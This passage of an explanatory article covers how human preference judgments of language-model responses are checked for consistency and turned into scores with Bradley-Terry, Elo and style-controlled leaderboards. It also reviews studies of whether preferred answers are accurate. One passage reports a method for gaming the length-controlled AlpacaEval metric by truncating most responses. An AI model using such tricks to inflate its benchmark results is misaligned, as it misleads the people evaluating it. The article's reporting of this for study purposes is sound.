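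The Spearman-Brown formula also assumes that annotators' errors are independent. If annotators miss the mistake in C because the response is well written, adding more annotators only makes C's undeserved second place more stable.

### Cycles

A project can check one annotator's judgments from a single session for cycles. Suppose an annotator compares the Moon responses in pairs and prefers A to each of the others. They also prefer B to D because D is vague, D to C because C is false, and C to B because C is easier to read. Each choice is sensible, but the last three form a cycle, so no ranking of B, C and D can agree with all of them.

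Counting cycles doesn't require inspecting every set of three responses. In a set without a cycle, exactly one response beats the other two. So one can count the sets that have such a winner and subtract them from the total:

cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w(w − 1)/2

Here n is the number of responses, w is the number of comparisons a response wins, and the sum runs over all the responses. In the example, A wins three comparisons and the others win one each, which gives 4 − 3 = 1 cycle.

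Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend turning the count into the coefficient of consistency, devised by the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith:

coefficient of consistency = 1 − (cycles / largest possible number of cycles)

For n responses, the largest possible number is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even. For four responses the maximum is 2, so the annotator above scores 0.5.

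That score is no better than guessing. If a coin flip decides each of the three pairs in a set of three responses, there are eight possible outcomes. Two of them are cycles, so a quarter of such sets will contain a cycle on average. Four responses contain four sets of three, so guessing produces one cycle on average.

| Responses | Sets of three | Most cycles possible | Average cycles from coin flips | Average coefficient from coin flips |
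|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 84 | 30 | 21 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 1,140 | 330 | 285 | 0.14 |

If the judgments on a single set of four responses contain no cycles, that is only weak evidence of consistency, because coin flips would give the same result 37.5% of the time. Three such sets in a row would happen by chance only about 5% of the time.

A full ranking can't contain a cycle, so the absence of cycles doesn't show that the annotator was reliable. Pokharel and colleagues give the example of a method that puts the items in a random order and reports every comparison based on that order. It would have a perfect coefficient but produce a different order each time. To check reliability, a project that collects rankings can have annotators repeat some of them later, or add a few separate comparisons of the same responses.

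Careful annotators also produce cycles, mostly when the responses are similar. Suppose three responses are ordered by quality, and an annotator prefers the better of two neighbours 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the three comparisons will form a cycle about 22% of the time, almost as often as with coin flips. If the annotator prefers the better neighbour 90% of the time, the rate falls to about 2%. *The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* (2020), a study in which people judged which of two coloured virtual objects was closer, also warns that similar items often lead to inconsistent choices.

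The same study points out that annotators can agree with each other even when each is inconsistent. If they all weigh vagueness, falsehood and jargon as in the Moon example, they will all produce the same cycle, so they will agree perfectly even though each has a coefficient of 0.5.

Annotators can switch criteria in this way even when they are paying attention, which limits what cycles can reveal. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) recommends counting cycles as a cheaper alternative to a repeat test, because no one has to come back for a second session. But the method assumes that the annotator applies one fixed criterion, so it is less suitable for broad questions such as overall quality. A cycle in judgments of clarity alone is stronger evidence of a problem than a cycle in judgments of overall quality.

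Ties create other kinds of inconsistency. An annotator may find A and B equally good, and B and C equally good, yet prefer A to C. These judgments are strictly contradictory, but they can be honest if two differences too small to notice add up to a noticeable one. According to *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017), allowing ties raises the maximum number of inconsistent sets of three among four items from two to all four. Projects that accept ties should therefore count inconsistent sets that involve ties separately from true cycles, and shouldn't use the usual formula for the coefficient.

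Few annotators will compare every pair. Pokharel and colleagues show that if a project chooses pairs at random, the share of cycles among the completed sets of three is an unbiased estimate of the share among all sets of three. The method needs a lot of data, because an annotator who has judged 40% of the pairs will have completed only about 6% of the sets. All three comparisons in a set must also come from the same person. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that pooling judgments from three annotators with different preferences can produce a cycle even when each annotator is perfectly consistent.

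The final ranking can be stable even when the judgments contain many cycles. In simulations by Pokharel and colleagues with a coefficient of 0.5, two independent rankings of 20 items put about 78% of the pairs in the same order. With 100 items, this rose to about 90% because each item took part in more comparisons. When the researchers tested language models, the model with the fewest cycles never had the most repeatable rankings.

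### Carelessness, near-ties and differences of view

Low agreement can have different causes, which need different remedies. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, such as inattention or unclear guidelines, from signal, meaning disagreement that reflects people's beliefs and experience. Projects should reduce the noise and record the signal. Near-ties need their own category because an attentive annotator with no strong view may choose either response.

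| | Repeating the same pair | Agreement on easy pairs | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Choices often change | Low | Common, even among very different responses |
| Near-ties | Choices often change | High | Common among similar responses |
| Differences of view | Choices rarely change | High, unless the views bear on them | Rare, if each annotator applies one standard |

Carelessness is the easiest to test for, because it also causes mistakes on questions with a known answer. Ai and colleagues asked their annotators which version placed the advertisement earlier and had them enter its text. They then replaced the judgments of annotators who failed these checks.

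How much an annotator reads is a less certain guide. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how annotators read pairs of responses before choosing, found no link between reading less of a response and disagreeing more with others. Annotators reread something in 54% of trials, and they were more likely to reread the response they chose than the one they rejected. They may have been confirming their choice more than looking for faults in it. The study suggests asking questions about the later parts of each response to encourage annotators to finish reading.

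When two responses are nearly tied in quality, the project can accept ties, or collect more judgments if it needs to detect a small difference. It doesn't need new annotators or longer instructions. In Casu and colleagues' results, most disagreements were between one annotator who marked a tie and another who chose a response, which looks more like near-ties than a clash of values.

The best evidence about differences of view comes from reading the disputed pairs. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 of them from each of two datasets. Many of the disagreements came from taste, including how long people wanted a response to be. Others arose when a model refused a request, either for safety reasons or because it said it lacked the ability. Annotators also missed errors or differed over how much an error mattered. A rule in the instructions can settle some of these questions, such as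 how to treat extra length. If the ranking is supposed to represent the public, though, it would be better to report the disagreement.

Comparing self-agreement with agreement between people gives a rough measure of how much their views differ. Suppose that on a certain pair, one annotator would choose B over C with probability p₁ each time and another with probability p₂. Then

average self-agreement − agreement with each other = (p₁ − p₂)²

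For instance, if the first would choose B 90% of the time and the second 50%, their self-agreement rates are 82% and 50%, which average 66%. They agree with each other 50% of the time, so the gap is 16 points, which is the square of the difference between 0.9 and 0.5. If both would choose B 60% of the time, self-agreement and mutual agreement are both 52%. These figures are low because the choice is a near-tie, and they don't indicate any difference of view.

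Results from the 2010 translation contests suggest that annotators were unsure of their rankings and also had lasting differences with each other. Kappa was 0.65 between an annotator's two attempts at a ranking and 0.49 between annotators. However, annotators may remember their first attempt, which can inflate self-agreement and make a near-tie look like a difference of view.

By the same formula, two annotators' agreement with each other can't exceed their average self-agreement on the same pairs. But self-agreement in the three-day repeat test was 68%, lower than the 71–80% agreement between people in the study by Jin and colleagues and the study of AI-written research reports. The repeated pairs were probably harder to judge. Both responses in each pair came from the same model, and one drew on personal information about the user.

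A stable difference between annotators may reflect a mistake rather than a legitimate preference. An annotator who believes that the Moon doesn't rotate can pass every consistency check as easily as one who knows the facts and dislikes jargon. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotator, and notes that these sources can interact. In this example, the ambiguous task ("which is better?") lets one annotator judge by a false belief and the other by taste. Asking both whether the Moon rotates would show which one is mistaken.

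Casu and colleagues left out one of their six annotators, who agreed with the other five less than those five agreed among themselves (0.49 against 0.56). This might reflect inattention or a different idea of a good answer, and having the annotator judge a few pairs twice would have helped to show which. Leaving out the person who agrees least will usually raise the agreement figure in either case. Casu and colleagues also checked their main result for pairs on which both the human and the judge model chose a side, and the same judge model came first with all six annotators included.

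## Turning judgments into scores

After checking the judgments, a project has to combine them into a score for each response or each model. The simplest way is to count.

### Counting

The three rankings of the Moon responses in the Kendall's W example give these scores:

| Response | Win rate | Average rank | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct and clear) | 89% | 1.3 | +67% |
| C (clear but false) | 67% | 2.0 | +33% |
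| B (correct but full of jargon) | 44% | 2.7 | 0% |
| D (vague) | 0% | 4.0 | −100% |

Each ranking compares A with three other responses, so three rankings give nine comparisons, and A wins eight of them. When every annotator ranks every response, average rank contains the same information as the win rate, because a response ranked second out of four has beaten two others. The best-minus-worst score is the share of annotators who put a response first minus the share who put it last. It ignores the middle ranks, so B would still score 0% if all three annotators had put it second.

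Counting works well when all the responses or models face the same opponents. When they don't, it can mislead, because counting methods ignore indirect evidence, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, point out. Suppose annotators compare four models, with 100 judgments for each of these pairs:

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| P and R | 50 wins each |
| R and S | R wins 90, S wins 10 |
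| Q and S | Q wins 60, S wins 40 |

Q has a win rate of 60% against S, and P has a win rate of 50% against R. P is probably the better model despite its lower win rate, because R beats S easily, although nobody compared P with Q.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model makes use of such chains. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. It gives each competitor a positive number called its strength, s, and sets the chance of winning equal to the competitor's share of the two strengths:

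P(1 beats 2) = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂)

The odds of a win are then s₁/s₂, so odds multiply along a chain. In the example, P's odds against R are 1, R's odds against S are 9, and S's odds against Q are 40/60, or 2/3. Multiplying them gives 6, so P should beat Q six times for every loss, a win rate of 86%.

It's usually easier to add than to multiply, so most projects work with the logarithm of the strength, θ = ln s. This is the latent score, and the formula becomes

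P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁ − θ₂))

InstructGPT's reward model used the same curve to turn a difference in scores into a probability. The only change is that a reward model calculates each score from the text of the prompt and response, so it can also score responses that no annotator has seen.

The Bradley-Terry formula also follows from Thurstone's theory if impressions have a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, instead of a normal one. The formula then gives the exact probability that one impression is stronger than the other.

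### From votes to points

If annotators prefer model X to model Y in 60 of 100 comparisons, the odds are 60/40 = 1.5, so the gap between the latent scores is ln 1.5 = 0.41. Software gets the same answer by maximum likelihood, which finds the scores that make the observed judgments most probable.

Most leaderboards report scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. They convert a gap in latent scores to Elo points by multiplying it by 400/ln 10, or about 174. X is therefore 70 points ahead of Y.

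The standard error of the gap is 1/√(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of judgments and p is the win rate. Here it is 1/√24 = 0.20. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from 0.005 to 0.805, or about 1 to 140 points. So X might be almost equal to Y or beat it 69% of the time. With 400 judgments and the same win rate, the interval would narrow to about 36 to 105 points.

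| Gap in Elo points | Expected win rate of the stronger model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Gaps on leaderboards are often small. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the published code behind Arena's rankings, uses an older set of Arena votes as its example. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first with 1,124 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks tenth with 1,061. A 63-point gap means the first model would beat the tenth in only about 59% of comparisons.

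### Fitting many models at once

With many models, the software adjusts all the scores together until each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The resulting Bradley-Terry order can differ from the order by win rate only if some pairs of models are compared more often than others.

The calculation fails if one competitor wins every comparison, because raising its score always makes the data more probable, so the best estimate is infinite. Fang and colleagues give the exact condition, which Lester Ford proved in 1957. Finite scores exist only if, for every way of splitting the competitors into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Small sets of responses often fail this test. If every annotator prefers Moon response A to the other three, A has no finite score. The usual remedy is a small penalty on large scores, as in *From Uncertain Judgments to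 Calibrated Rankings* (2026). This keeps A's score finite, but the size of the penalty partly determines how far ahead A appears to be.

Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 200 points to every model's score leaves the predicted win rates unchanged, so each project has to fix the scale by convention. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a leaderboard based on votes by users of Scale's chat application, sets Llama 4 Maverick's score at 1,000. GPT-5 Chat's score of 1,113 on that leaderboard means it was 113 points ahead of Llama 4 Maverick, and it can't be compared with a score of 1,113 on Arena.

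For the same reason, a score can't show whether a response is good. The best of four bad responses still ranks first, and it can get the same score as the best of four excellent ones if it wins equally often.

### Plackett-Luce for full rankings

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of any length. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the annotator picks the best response, then the best of those remaining, and so on. At each step, the probability of choosing a response is its strength divided by the total strength of the responses still available.

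Suppose three responses X, Y and Z have strengths 3, 2 and 1. The chance of picking X first is 3/6, and the chance of then picking Y over Z is 2/3. The order X, Y, Z therefore has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3.

| Order | Probability |
|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 0.333 |
| Y, X, Z | 0.250 |
| X, Z, Y | 0.167 |
| Z, X, Y | 0.100 |
| Y, Z, X | 0.083 |
| Z, Y, X | 0.067 |

X comes before Y in three of these orders, and their probabilities add up to 0.6. Bradley-Terry gives the same figure, 3/(3 + 2), so a project that has collected both rankings and pairwise comparisons can use both formulas on the same scale.

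This model treats a ranking of four responses as three choices (the best of four, the best of the remaining three and the better of the last two), whereas splitting the ranking into pairs gives six comparisons. It therefore overstates the amount of evidence less than treating all six pairs as independent does. Splitting is still common, and Fang and colleagues note that the resulting estimates have a sound statistical interpretation even though the pairs are dependent. Because of that dependence, the margins of error need more care.

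Annotators don't always rank from best to worst. Someone ranking the Moon responses may discard the vague one first. This makes little difference for X, Y and Z. If annotators eliminated the worst response at each step, with the same pairwise preferences, the order X, Y, Z would have a probability of 0.327 instead of 0.333.

### Elo's running updates

The Elo system, which the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960, uses the same probability curve but updates the scores after every game:

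new score = old score + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a draw. The expected result is the win probability that the current scores imply, and K controls how far one game can move a score.

Elo scores depend on the order of the comparisons. Suppose two models, X and Y, start at 1,000 points with K = 32 and are compared twice, with each winning once. If X wins first, it rises to 1,016 and Y falls to 984. Y's later win then earns 17.5 points because Y was rated lower, so Y finishes at 1,001.5 and X at 998.5. If Y had won first, X would have finished ahead. A Bradley-Terry fit uses both results together and gives the models equal scores.

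Giving recent games more weight makes sense in chess because players improve and decline. A fixed version of a language model doesn't change, so there is no reason to give recent votes more weight than older ones.

A smaller K reduces the problem, but the scores take longer to settle. Suppose a model is compared with evenly matched opponents whose scores are correct. With K = 32, an error in its starting score halves after about 15 comparisons, but the score then keeps fluctuating around the true value by about 53 points. With K = 4, the fluctuation shrinks to about 19 points, but halving the error takes about 120 comparisons. *MedArena* (2026), which ranks models by clinicians' preferences, uses K = 4 and also fits a Bradley-Terry model.

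The word "Elo" on a leaderboard often refers only to the scale. LMSYS, the research group that started Arena, explains in *Does style matter?* (2024) that Arena used to call its Bradley-Terry scores Elo scores.

### Ties

The basic Bradley-Terry formula doesn't allow for ties. Many projects count each tie as half a win for each model, as *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) does. *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing answers to scientific questions, gets the same effect by including every vote twice and, for ties, counting one copy as a win for each model. The duplicates add no evidence, so treating them as new votes would make the margins of error too narrow.

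The rule for handling ties can change the scores a lot. If X wins 40 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 40, counting ties as half-wins gives X 60 out of 100 and a lead of 70 points. Leaving the ties out gives X 40 wins out of 60 and a lead of 120 points. Both figures are valid, but the first describes all the comparisons and the second only those in which annotators chose a winner.

More elaborate models, such as Roger Davidson's from 1970, give ties their own probability. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* proposes a more detailed tie model that fits Arena's votes significantly better. But if ties mostly come from easy prompts, as Tang and colleagues found, a model that explains ties only by how close the chatbots are in quality will get some of them wrong. A chatbot that happened to receive many easy prompts would look closer to its competitors than it is.

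Half-wins also discard the difference between "both good" and "both bad". Scale AI offers its users both options and scores each as 0.5.

### What the formulas assume

Bradley-Terry places every competitor on a single scale. Twenty models form 190 pairs, each of which could in principle have any win rate, but the formula describes them all with 19 differences in score. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the formula must therefore give A a win rate against C at least as high as A's against B and B's against C.

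Cycles break this rule. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. The scores would be stable but wrong about every comparison. Real data is rarely so extreme. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (discussed below) found that 19 of the 165 possible sets of three models in an 11-model dataset formed cycles. If coin flips decided each pair, about 41 would.

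A single scale can also hide a split among annotators. Suppose half of them prefer Moon response B to C 90% of the time because it is true, and the other half prefer C 90% of the time because it is clear. The pooled win rate is 50%, so B and C get equal scores, although no annotator considers them equal. Statisticians have developed models with a separate set of scores for each group. According to Fang and colleagues, two groups can generally, but not always, be recovered from win rates alone if there are at least five competitors and data on every pair. Recording which annotator gave each judgment makes the groups much easier to recover.

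The formulas also assume that the choice between two responses doesn't depend on which other responses are shown. Economists criticise this assumption with the example of a red bus and a blue bus. If half of commuters drive and half take a red bus, adding a blue bus that is otherwise identical should leave half of them driving, but the formula predicts that a third will choose each option.

The same thing happens when a set contains two nearly identical responses, which is common when one model writes several. If half of annotators prefer A and half prefer B, and a project adds a reworded copy of B, the people who prefer B split their first choices between the two versions. A then gets 50% of first choices and each version of B gets 25%. Scores fitted only to first choices would make A appear twice as strong as B, a lead of 120 points, although the two are equally popular. Comparing responses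 in pairs avoids this.

Finally, the usual calculation treats every judgment as independent. If the 100 judgments of X and Y came from 20 prompts with five annotators each, and judgments on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.3, the interval around the 70-point gap would widen from 1–140 to between −33 and 173. That interval includes zero, so it would no longer be clear that X is better. Even with independent votes, removing a few can change the order at the top, and *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) studies how few it takes.

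Which models are compared should also not depend on how good they are. This is difficult to ensure on a site where people choose their own model. In Scale AI's application, one of the two responses always comes from the model the user was already talking to, so the company adds a term to its calculation to account for any advantage this brings.

### Comparing the rating methods

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) tested four rating methods on two sets of human judgments. One set came from Arena and had 244,978 comparisons of 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 comparisons per model. The other, SLAM, had 2,858 comparisons of 11 models, with 501 to 529 per model.

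The methods were Elo, Bradley-Terry, Glicko and a Markov chain. Glicko refines Elo by also tracking how uncertain each score is, so that scores based on few comparisons move more. In the Markov chain, many imaginary walkers move from model to model. At each comparison, a walker moves to the winner, or stays if already there, with a fixed probability of 0.8. The models where walkers spend the most time rank highest.

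For sets of three models in which the first beat the second and the second beat the third, Daynauth and colleagues counted how often each method ranked them in that order. They also fitted each method to three-quarters of the data and used it to predict how many of the remaining comparisons each model would win. They scored these predictions with F1, which is 1 when the predicted and actual numbers of wins match.

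| | Elo | Bradley-Terry | Glicko | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order kept, Arena | 68.2% | 77.3% | 56.5% | 51.4% |
| Order kept, SLAM | 52.5% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| F1, Arena | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| F1, SLAM | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Correlation with win-rate order, Arena | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Correlation with win-rate order, SLAM | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

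The methods performed almost equally well on SLAM, where the schedule was nearly even, and mostly agreed with simple win rates. They diverged on Arena, where Bradley-Terry kept the order of the most sets and Elo made the best predictions.

Daynauth and colleagues nevertheless advise against Elo because its results depended heavily on K and on the order of the comparisons. A common fix for the order problem is to shuffle the comparisons many times and combine the results. They did this twice with 10,000 shuffles each, and the two runs still put the same two models in different orders. Two models that swap places after so much averaging are probably almost tied, so this may be less serious than it sounds. Daynauth and colleagues recommend Bradley-Terry for small or evenly scheduled datasets and Glicko for large uneven ones.

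The case for Glicko over Bradley-Terry is weaker than the case against Elo. It relies largely on the Arena predictions, where Bradley-Terry overestimated strong models such as GPT-4 Turbo. This is surprising, because a Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each model's total wins in the data used to fit it, and the remaining quarter of the votes should be similar. The way the study handled ties might explain the overestimates. Glicko also processes results over time, so it is less natural for models that don't change. Its main advantage is that it shows how uncertain new models' scores are, but a Bradley-Terry fit with confidence intervals does this too.

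Counting is enough when every annotator has ranked the same set of responses. Bradley-Terry is better when models have been compared with different opponents, and Plackett-Luce is better when the data consists of rankings.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

A Bradley-Terry fit can include other things that affect the vote. Voters tend to favour longer responses, for example, so a model might rank highly partly because it writes a lot. In August 2024, LMSYS introduced "style control" on Arena to separate this effect from the rest of a model's score. The adjusted formula is

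log-odds that 1 beats 2 = θ₁ − θ₂ + γz

where z measures how much longer the first response is and γ is the effect of length on the vote. The software estimates γ along with the models' scores. It can do so because the same two models write responses of different lengths to different prompts. If each tends to win when its response is unusually long, γ is positive.

LMSYS divides the difference in length by the combined length of the two responses, so a difference of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) counts for much more between responses of 20 and 40 tokens than between responses of 500 and 520. The full version includes similar terms for the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. With the features on a common scale, length had a coefficient of 0.249, and no formatting feature had one above 0.031. A coefficient of 0.249 equals 43 points on the Elo scale, enough to raise a 50% win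 rate to 56%.

The adjustment changed some models' ranks considerably:

| Model | Before | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Adjusting for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus more than adjusting for length alone did, despite the small formatting coefficients. Long responses usually have more lists and headings, so a fit that includes both length and formatting assigns most of their shared effect to length.

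Arena has since added terms for other influences. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. In 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* reports two biases in these votes. Voters favoured the response on the left, and models did better if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. The fit now includes a term for each bias.

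Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues applied a similar method in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). In the benchmark they used, a judge model compares each model's responses to 805 prompts with those of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. They estimated how often each model would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's. Their formula has one term for the model, one for the difference in length and one for the difficulty of the prompt. After fitting it, they set the length term to zero and calculated the win rate from the other two.

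One test of the adjustment compared the baseline model's normal responses with those it gave when asked to be brief or detailed. Before the adjustment, its win rate ranged from 22.9% when brief to 64.3% when detailed. Afterwards, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between the benchmark's ranking and Arena's also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, so the adjusted judge agreed better with Arena's voters. However, the voters' own biases still affected Arena's ranking, which was not yet adjusted for style.

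The adjustment also created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues took a set of GPT-4 responses and cut most of them down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and of similar length. The calculation then attributed the losses to the responses' short length. The adjusted win rate was 25.9%, although the responses won only 3.7% of the time. Limiting the size of the length effect lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the actual rate.

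### When length carries content

Adjusting for position is safe because appearing on the left can't make a response better. Adjusting for length is less safe because useful content can make a response longer. If Moon response A had included the fact that the Moon's orbit takes a little over 27 days, it would have been longer and more informative. Opening with "What a great question!" would have made it longer but no more informative. A token count doesn't distinguish between these additions, so adjusting for length removes credit for both.

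LMSYS acknowledges this problem, giving the example of a reasoning question where working step by step may make a model's answer both longer and better. The regression can't separate voters' preference for longer answers from their preference for better ones.

If X beats Y 60% of the time, the raw gap is 70 points. If X's responses are also longer by one unit of LMSYS's length measure, adjusting with LMSYS's coefficient of 0.249 removes 43 points and leaves 27, or a win rate of 54%. But if half of the apparent length effect came from useful content, a fair adjustment would leave about 49 points, and the votes fit both figures equally well.

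Scale AI adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting, because its users tended to prefer responses that took longer to load. The company suggests that people may associate the wait with more careful work. But some models take longer because they reason more before answering, which can improve the response. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd to 7th place, and part of that drop may be a penalty for reasoning that made its answers better.

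The effects of style can also differ between tasks. In August 2025, Arena went back to an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit for its ranking of models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently from chat votes.

To separate the effect of length from that of content, a project could pad some existing responses with empty phrases, trim others without removing any facts, and have annotators compare the versions. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of this kind. Without such evidence, it is best to publish both the unadjusted and adjusted rankings. The unadjusted ranking shows which responses people prefer as the models write them, and the adjusted one estimates which they would prefer if the responses were equally long and similarly formatted. If a model ranks highly in both, length and formatting probably don't explain its position.

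Neither ranking corrects for false statements. Moon response C is short and has no headings, lists or bold type, so style control would not reduce its advantage over B.

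## Testing whether the preferred response is the more accurate one

Scores computed from preferences can rank a false response above a true one even when they are precise, stable and adjusted for length. To measure how often this happens, researchers have to determine which response is more accurate without relying on the annotators' choices.

### Sources of outside evidence

The most direct evidence comes from having someone who hasn't seen the preferences look up the claims in each response. Reference answers make this faster but can be incomplete. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026), people judged 136 answers against references and looked up 12 of them on the web, which changed eight labels. Those 12 were probably the doubtful cases, so the other labels may well be more reliable.

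A researcher can also plant errors in one of two responses and see whether annotators prefer the other. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, did this with pairs of long factual responses from one model, adding one to three errors to one response in each pair. Three non-expert annotators called a tie in 18% of their judgments on average. In the rest, they chose the response without planted errors 76.83% of the time. Noticing the errors in 54% of these judgments and guessing in the others would give about the same result, since 0.54 + 0.46/2 = 0.77. The test is imperfect because the unaltered response may also have contained errors.

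A related method deliberately varies the quality of the responses. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and practising lawyers compared them in pairs. The lawyers' individual choices matched the intended order only about 67% of the time. Combining the choices on each task recovered the order much better, with an average rank correlation of 0.908. The comparison tests whether lawyers recognise better legal work in general, and accuracy is only part of that.

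Experts can also mark every mistake they find and weight each by its seriousness. This catches errors that nobody planted, but it takes a lot of expert time and assumes that the experts are right.

Yang and colleagues explain why later outcomes, such as whether a patient recovered or a lawyer won the case, often aren't the best evidence of a response's quality. A strong legal brief can lose because the facts or the judge were against it, so a ranking that predicted verdicts might only reflect which clients had good cases. Outcomes are more useful when they depend mainly on the response, such as whether a program passes its tests.

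### Confident errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early test on summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, reported in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. One group of crowd workers rated the overall quality of 900 texts from 1 to 5. A different group checked each text for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality ratings most. Factual errors lowered them too, but by much less.

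That result could mean that the people rating quality didn't care much about factual errors, or that they didn't notice them. Hosking and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether people notice errors. They gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and crowd workers again marked the errors. The researchers then carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

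The crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more in the assertive responses than in the cautious ones. They judged the cautious responses less accurate than responses written without a special instruction, but the researchers found the cautious responses more accurate, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that they weren't neutral checkers, because they had designed the experiment. The models were also much weaker than today's. But the effect is plausible, because a confident tone makes checking seem unnecessary. Crowd workers' ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with other workers' ratings of quality. This alone doesn't show that people reward confidence for its own sake, since good responses may also sound more certain.

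The same study found a halo effect in judgments of accuracy. As an attention check, some pairs included a response that the model had written for a different prompt. Crowd workers correctly marked these responses as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though an off-topic statement can be true.

### Experts and crowds in translation

Inexperienced judges can also rate work too low. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues re-examined the 2020 WMT translation contest. Professional translators assessed ten sets of translations, some by humans, in each of two language pairs. They marked up to five errors in each segment, usually a sentence. A major error carried a penalty of 5 points, a minor one 1 point and a minor punctuation error 0.1.

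The resulting rankings correlated weakly with WMT's official ranking for English to German, and negatively for Chinese to English. The professionals ranked both human translations from Chinese above all the machine translations. WMT's crowd workers had judged one of the two, and ranked it last of nine. For English to German, the professionals put in third place a human translation that freely paraphrased the original, behind the other two human translations, while the official ranking put it last of ten. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers favour literal translations because these are easier to check.

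The judges' expertise seems to have mattered more than the error marking. A separate group of professionals only rated each segment from 0 to 6, and their ranking of the systems mostly agreed with the one from error marking. The crowd workers were at a disadvantage in Chinese to English, however, which may explain some of their disagreement with the professionals. They compared each translation with a reference translation instead of the Chinese original.

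### Choosing an answer known to be false

Even an annotator who knows that a response is false may choose it. Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024), in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, showed people pairs of ChatGPT answers about events too recent to be in the model's training data. One answer stated that the model lacked the information, and the other confidently gave false information. The instructions stated that one of the two was false. Even so, people picked the false answer in 69.6% of 355 choices.

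In another version, participants had to judge whether a sentence from their chosen answer was true, and had to wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong. This made almost no difference, and participants still chose the falsehood in 68.25% of 400 choices. Those who chose it got the true-or-false question right 85% of the time, so most of them knew it was false.

The experiment doesn't show that people prefer a false explanation to a true one, because the honest answer contained no information about the event. Choosing Moon response C over "I don't know" is different from choosing it over A. Participants also had no use for the information, and some may have picked the reply that looked more like an answer. When asked directly, they rated accuracy as more important than confidence.

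The figures also depend heavily on who took part. The 400 choices came from only 80 people. People with bachelor's degrees chose the falsehood 76% of the time, compared with 16% for those with graduate education and 10% for those who had finished only high school. The last two groups made only 54 choices in total, but differences this large suggest that another sample could give a very different result.

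The experiment shows that telling annotators which response is false may not be enough to make them reject it. The instructions also have to specify how much weight to give accuracy.

### Clinicians' preferences

Doctors should be better than crowd workers at noticing medical errors, and they have good reason to care about them. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, August 2026) reports a study of whether clinicians prefer more accurate and safer responses. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons between responses from 13 models, without knowing which model wrote each response. The prompts covered 76 specialties and ranged from short questions to descriptions of patients.

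Clinicians also rated responses from −2 to 2 on several criteria, including accuracy and harmlessness. A score of 2 meant strong performance, 1 meant generally good with minor issues, and 0 meant mixed. A score of −1 meant the response could mislead or left out something important, and −2 meant it was dangerous or seriously misleading. Elhassan and colleagues counted any score of −1 or −2 as a failure.

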